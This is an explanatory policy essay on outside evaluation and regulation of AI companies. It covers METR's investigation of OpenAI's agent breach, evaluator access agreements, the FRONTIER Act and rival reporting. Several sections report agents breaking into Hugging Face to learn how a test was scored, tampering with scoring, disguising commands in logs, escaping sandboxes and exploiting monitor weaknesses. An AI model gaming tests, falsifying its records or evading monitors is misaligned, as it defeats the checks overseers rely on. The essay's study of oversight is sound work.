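The most detailed public result of inside access so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

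OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded from the records that the agents were instead mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

In that test, ExploitGym, an agent has to hack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents stuck on these tasks had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never added that check, so the agents could already have cheated successfully.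 Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to replace the target program, alter their logs or tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it.

A developer worried about stolen answers can guard them more closely, but that would not have stopped agents from attacking another company to learn about a check that did not exist. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more.

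METR also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised an action by making the log show a different command from the one it ran. These attempts were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an auditor who trusts a company's records also has to consider whether its models have altered them.

#### How did the choice of records affect the findings?

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR told OpenAI that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for use of the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced them to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant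 activity on the board.

The extra records made a large difference. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that it took the investigators until their last day to understand how the agents had organized themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first offered, METR would have published a much less accurate report and might not have known it.

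OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. It chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure was also out of scope. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the Times that the takeover was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The investigators could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

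Even within these limits, the investigators had too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. METR caught a number of errors in the analysis late and expects that others remain. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or nearly $70,000 a day.

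### What have other evaluations found?

Inside access has also let evaluators attack companies' systems for monitoring their own agents. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with access to code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. METR's *Updates* page lists a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, which also found several new vulnerabilities.

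The public learned very little about the weaknesses at OpenAI. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

Some evaluations cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or covering their tracks. Although each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, a regulator could learn from the report, months before the Hugging Face breach, that such behavior was an industry-wide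 problem, which no single company's disclosures would have shown.

Evaluators also review risk reports that companies write about themselves. METR (2026) commented on each of the five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The stated reason was intellectual property for four redactions and public safety for one. METR considered the redactions reasonable overall, but had minor objections to some of the labels and a reservation about one redaction.

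This kind of review depends on how much of the underlying evidence the evaluator can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that another Anthropic report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the company's models. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR through other projects. An evaluator with only the published text would have had to trust Anthropic's summaries of it.

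### What did Anthropic and OpenAI agree to?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and proposed placing evaluators inside companies as a first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, with "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

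Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. It has three tiers of evaluators:

- In the first tier, evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
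- In the third, they also get access similar to an employee's. METR is the only one at this level.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire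 will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported; OpenAI calls this a first phase |
| Systems seen | Internal tools, much as the company's risk staff see them; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones; related training data and monitoring records | METR: one training run. Transluce: approved models and safety documents. Goodfire: model internals |
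| Talks with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others | Transluce: approved researchers. Others: not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | No company veto; METR may criticize redactions | Two reports; limits on using what staff say | After OpenAI's redactions |
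| Payment | None | Not reported | None to METR under its usual policy; others not reported |
| Reports to government | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The rules on talking to staff differ most. At Anthropic, an employee who thinks METR has overlooked something can usually just tell the team. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a manager's decision would probably hesitate. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers then at least know that a gap exists.

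OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some technical information from their evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical obstacles or intellectual property. Anthropic doesn't share model architecture with METR because METR also works with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if they really matter. METR also keeps the work of its six-person team at Anthropic from its other staff, including those on other Anthropic projects. There is reason for these precautions, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

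#### Do the agreements keep the companies' promises?

Anthropic's agreement comes close to what Amodei proposed, though only for one evaluator. It probably moves METR's work toward AAL-2, because the team can look into practices across the company and choose what to pursue. Whether the work reaches that level depends on what METR can check in practice.

OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, accused it of quietly retreating from Altman's pledge.

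OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, says that evaluators get access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The two positions are compatible, because Apollo can learn a great deal about the four claims it examines but could easily miss a problem that nobody thought to include. Employees who can talk freely with each other are often the ones who notice such problems.

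Both companies do better against the voluntary White House accord, which sets a lower standard. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in late September after meeting President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That promise is so broad that either agreement appears to satisfy it, and a much weaker one might too. OpenAI presented its program as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge.

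If evaluators have no separate channel to government, regulators will learn only what the evaluators publish after redaction. That is more than regulators knew before, but a company might want to keep a serious weakness out of a public report.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end access?

METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free computing credits for its investigations, including the $400,000 worth it used at OpenAI, but these cover the work itself and are not profit that METR would be reluctant to lose.

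Other evaluators have closer financial ties. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to reporting by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests some independence, but to Mowshowitz its work for OpenAI still looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic plans to use Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's own rule that evaluators of frontier models should be economically and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with this partnership.

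An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on companies for access. In a footnote to its report on the breach, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid about such pressure, and others may feel it without saying so. An evaluator that depended on a company for both money and access would presumably feel it more strongly.

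No law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. AI companies also choose their own evaluators, as plants in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors before the experiment there. To limit this power, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

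### What would the FRONTIER Act change?

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make outside checks a legal duty in the United States. It would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would sort them into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out each tier's duties. Larger companies would also have all the duties of smaller ones.

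| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; get an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
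| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, argues in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying the rules to investment spares smaller innovators needless red tape. But a company has to pass both thresholds to enter a tier, so one that spent $20 billion on AI and earned only $1 billion would not need an IVO, however capable its models were. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

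The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than state laws do. Its definition includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under the bill, but arguably had no duty to report it under the state definition.

#### Audits and IVOs

The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model or suspend its use, even inside the company.

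"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple reading. Many people would reject that gamble, especially if the benefits went to the company's customers and the damage fell on everyone else. The IVO would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably.

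The bill deals with conflicts of interest in two ways. A company and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, although the company may pay for the audit. IVOs would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from, under detailed rules that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if:

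- its plan for assessing companies was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- it lost its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it broke its other duties under the act;
- a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

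The last ground gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It keeps its license if the developer ignores the report, but it can lose its whole business if it stays silent about a weakness that later comes to light.

A company would still choose its own licensed IVO. It could pick the least demanding one, which would give IVOs that wanted customers a reason to be lenient. The bill's sponsors anticipate this problem to some extent, and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how independent IVOs are.

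LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action by early September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audit requirement. The company may also like the part that would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such state laws. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and could enforce some of the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation per day.

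### Should private organizations do this work?

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out the theory behind IVOs in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete, which would give them a reason to develop better and cheaper methods. Governments would oversee a few regulators instead of writing detailed technical rules that soon go out of date. Fathom makes much the same case. Fathom and Clark both have an interest in the outcome, since Fathom has built its work around the idea and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

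Private verifiers can probably hire specialists faster than a government agency, and METR's work shows that they can find things companies missed. Competition is the weaker part of the argument, because a stricter verifier may attract fewer developers. According to Tom's Hardware, critics of Anthropic's agreement with METR point to similar conflicts of interest in accounting and conclude that only governments should do this work. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can revoke the license of a regulator that fails to deliver. That threat works only if the government finds out about the failure, and a catastrophe may reveal it too late.

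Someone would therefore have to check the verifiers before anything went wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditing firm's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit would be well suited to repeating a random sample of assessments, as was done in Gujarat. A second team could re-examine the same transcripts and alerts without recreating the original incident.

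Another objection is that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warned that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test settings. An IVO license could make such results look more certain than they are, especially if the public takes approval as a guarantee.

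But METR learned much at OpenAI without having to predict how a model would behave. Its investigators established what the agents had done, which tasks were broken and how an agent could have hidden from a monitor. An IVO could similarly check whether staff investigated an alert or the company ran the tests it had promised. Such findings can be firm even if a forecast of catastrophic risk is not, and they would be more useful to a regulator than an overall verdict that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers.

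Companies object that deeper access would expose their secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, doesn't think this justifies special treatment. She told the Times that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aviation systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. An AI company's secrets may be easier to steal, since a researcher can remember a training method and take it to a competitor. That is one reason evaluators at OpenAI worked on company devices that never left the building. Still, Khlaaf's comparison weakens the case for letting a company decide which employees an evaluator may talk to.

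## Will rival companies report one another?

An AI company most wants to keep its secrets from competitors, who are also the outsiders best able to recognize misconduct. They train similar models, run similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. Safeguards take time and money, so competitors also gain if a regulator restrains a company that skimps on them. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

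But reporting a rival is risky. The rival can retaliate with a complaint of its own, and a regulator that investigates a practice at one company will probably ask whether the others do the same. METR's review of four developers in early 2026 found an industry-wide problem of agents acting against their users' intentions, so an accuser can rarely be sure that its own agents haven't done the same. A scandal can also hurt the whole industry if customers stop trusting AI agents in general.

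### When is mutual silence stable?

Suppose two companies, A and B, both run AI agents without enough monitoring, and each knows that the other does. If neither reports the other, each earns 10, in invented units. If only one reports, it wins customers worth 4 from its rival. If both report, neither wins customers. Any report also leads the regulator to investigate both companies, which costs each of them 6 in fines, delays and bad publicity.

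| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
| A reports B | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If A expects B to stay silent, A earns 10 by staying silent too and only 8 by reporting. B faces the same choice, so silence is stable as long as the new customers are worth less than the investigation costs. Silence breaks down if the companies distrust each other. If A thinks B will report with probability p, A expects 10(1 − p) from silence and 8(1 − p) + 4p from reporting, so A does better by reporting if p is more than one third.

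Leniency for the first company to report can persuade a company to report a rival even when the two trust each other. If the regulator spared A the whole cost of the investigation, A would earn 14 by reporting a silent B. Sparing it slightly more than a third of the cost would be enough. But a regulator can't waive bad publicity. If publicity made up 5 of the 6 units of cost, A would earn only 9 by reporting, even with full leniency, and would keep quiet.

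A company that doesn't share a rival's bad practice has less to fear from an investigation and may report the rival even if regulators offer no leniency in return. Regulators should therefore expect rivals to report what only one company does and to say little about problems they all have.

Competition authorities use leniency against cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices or divide up markets. In the European Union, the first member to reveal a cartel can escape its fine entirely. The truck maker MAN did so and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined four other manufacturers a total of about €2.9 billion in 2016. But cartel members can prove what happened because they took part, whereas an AI company seldom has documents from inside a rival. Leniency is also a weaker incentive when the penalty is small, so it would work better under the EU's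 AI Act than under California's SB 53, whose penalties are mostly trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both used the models' public developer interfaces and relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, and each published its own report on August 27.

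Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For much of the work, an AI agent played the users in long simulated conversations, and a Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes or advice on planning terrorist attacks. In most cases, a simple direct request was enough. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests, but it wrongly refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

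OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- When a user's request conflicted with the instructions the model had received from its developer, the Claude models followed the right instructions slightly more often than o3 did.
- They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On questions that tempt models to make up facts, they refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. The OpenAI models refused less but made up more.
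- In tests of scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of bad behavior, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first.

Both reports include results that favor the competitor, which makes them more believable. But each company had designed its tests around its own models. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had used to successfully attack other models, so it may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic's setup for giving models tools suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 percent of all conversations. Anthropic also left out tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. Neither company considered the results a precise ranking.

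Another laboratory with the same access could repeat these tests, so a regulator would not have to trust either company's account. But the exercise covered only released models and needed both companies' consent, which a company with something to hide would probably refuse. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination, and think publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

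### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

American developers have been much more willing to accuse Chinese competitors than to accuse each other. The accusations concern distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

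In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the claims. In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic to hold back China's AI industry.

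Anthropic made a more specific accusation in September against Moonshot, which runs the Kimi chatbot. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented the answers as Kimi's and used the exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

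The US government has backed the general claim. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. China called the accusations unfounded and said distillation is common in the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The agencies' support is strong evidence if they had their own intelligence, but adds little if they relied on the accusers' logs.

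The American companies published totals and descriptions of the campaigns, but nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that outsiders would need to verify the claims. Anthropic's logs can show that a group of accounts sent millions of requests, but linking those accounts to a company takes other evidence, such as payment records. Only the accused company knows for certain what it trained on. Similar answers from two models don't prove copying, because both may have learned from the same text. Outsiders also can't compare parameters, as researchers did with Huawei's and Alibaba's models, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret.

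Anthropic's claim about forwarded questions was easier to test. A regulator could have sent Kimi messages containing random phrases and asked Anthropic which phrases had reached its servers. Anthropic could not have guessed the phrases, so a correct answer would have confirmed the forwarding without exposing anyone else's conversations. The test would not have shown that Moonshot trained on the responses. Anthropic says it has disrupted the schemes it found, so the test would now work only on a new scheme.

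In terms of the payoff example, the accusers risk very little, because an investigation of Moonshot by American authorities would barely harm Anthropic and OpenAI, and they could gain if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. Companies outside China may also train on rivals' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. That would not necessarily have broken any rules, because the permitted uses of a model's outputs depend on its terms.

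Even if the accusations are true, distillation accounts for only part of China's progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Following includes distillation, but also reading published research and adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work.

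### The exchange over limits on AI capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures in a disagreement about how to limit AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, started it on November 22 with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p over a large sample of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

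OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would base the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, according to Anews.

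Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), welcoming OpenAI's disclosure and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in return. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data.

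Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the abilities of finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
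|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game a loss limit, and that it would push them to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

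Pachocki had already conceded that his measure ignores advances outside pretraining, so the two disagree mainly about how much this matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among openly available models, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors embedded in companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

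The exchange gave regulators information that outsiders could not have measured. For instance, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, well below outside estimates. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold to decide which companies it covers. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained one model above the threshold, but a newer company could build very capable models without reaching it.

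Rivalry probably encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose their curves. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic released its own curve within two weeks of OpenAI's. Outsiders can't yet check either curve, and OpenAI's figures come from predictions of its private codebase. An auditor with access to both companies' models could test them on the same unpublished text. The auditor would have to calculate the loss per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

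### What may competitors tell each other?

Companies can also warn one another directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. The distillation campaigns show why this is useful. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. IBTimes UK, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, which had looser defenses. A description of the accounts and methods involved could have helped OpenAI prepare.

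Antitrust law limits what competitors can discuss. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that exchange future prices or launch dates may be accused of coordinating them. Sharing technical warnings is safer. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint promise to hold back better models is riskier, because it limits competition even if the purpose is safety. To reduce the risk, companies could adopt limits individually, or Congress could exempt such agreements or set the limits itself.

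A warning to competitors doesn't necessarily reach a regulator. Regular contact could also make it easier for companies to stay silent about one another, since companies that trust each other are less afraid that someone will report first. A regulator could require the Forum's members to send it a copy of any serious warning they share.

### Which reports could a regulator use?

In the United States, a company that doubts a rival's advertising claim can challenge it before the National Advertising Division, which the industry funds. The advertiser then has to provide evidence for the claim, and can submit confidential data that the competitor sees only in summary. The division can't impose fines, but it can refer advertisers to the Federal Trade Commission if they ignore its decisions.

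This arrangement would suit many disputes about AI, because a company has to support its claim once an accuser gives a good reason to doubt it. If a developer said it monitored all its agents, a competitor could explain why that was technically doubtful, and the developer would have to show its records to the body but not to the competitor. The EU's complaint channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model is narrower, since a rival developer usually builds on its own models.

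Rivals are best placed to report on released models and on attacks against their own systems. They can give a regulator the prompts they used, so that it can repeat the tests, or their logs, so that it can compare them with the other company's. Hugging Face could have shared its logs this way after OpenAI's agents broke in. Rivals also know which safeguards are practical. If a developer told a regulator that some form of monitoring was impossible, a competitor that already used it could demonstrate it.

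Claims about a rival's training data, motives or internal models, or about who was behind a group of accounts, need independent confirmation. Test results need it too when they are close to a legal or safety threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outside assessors repeat such tests, but warns that evaluators' methods differ so much that their findings are hard to compare. A regulator would therefore need the accuser's exact prompts, settings and scoring rules, as well as its conclusions.

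## What can foreign governments contribute?

Foreign governments can get information that journalists, nonprofits and rivals can't. They have intelligence services, public institutes that test models, and legal powers over companies that sell in their countries. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the European Commission has more legal power over them than any other foreign authority because they want to sell in the EU.

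### What can the European Commission demand?

As recently as May 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off a public debate about AI and hacking, but had not been given access.

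Since August 2 the Commission has been able to insist. The AI Act, in the Commission's own online edition, gives it four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- Under *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply.
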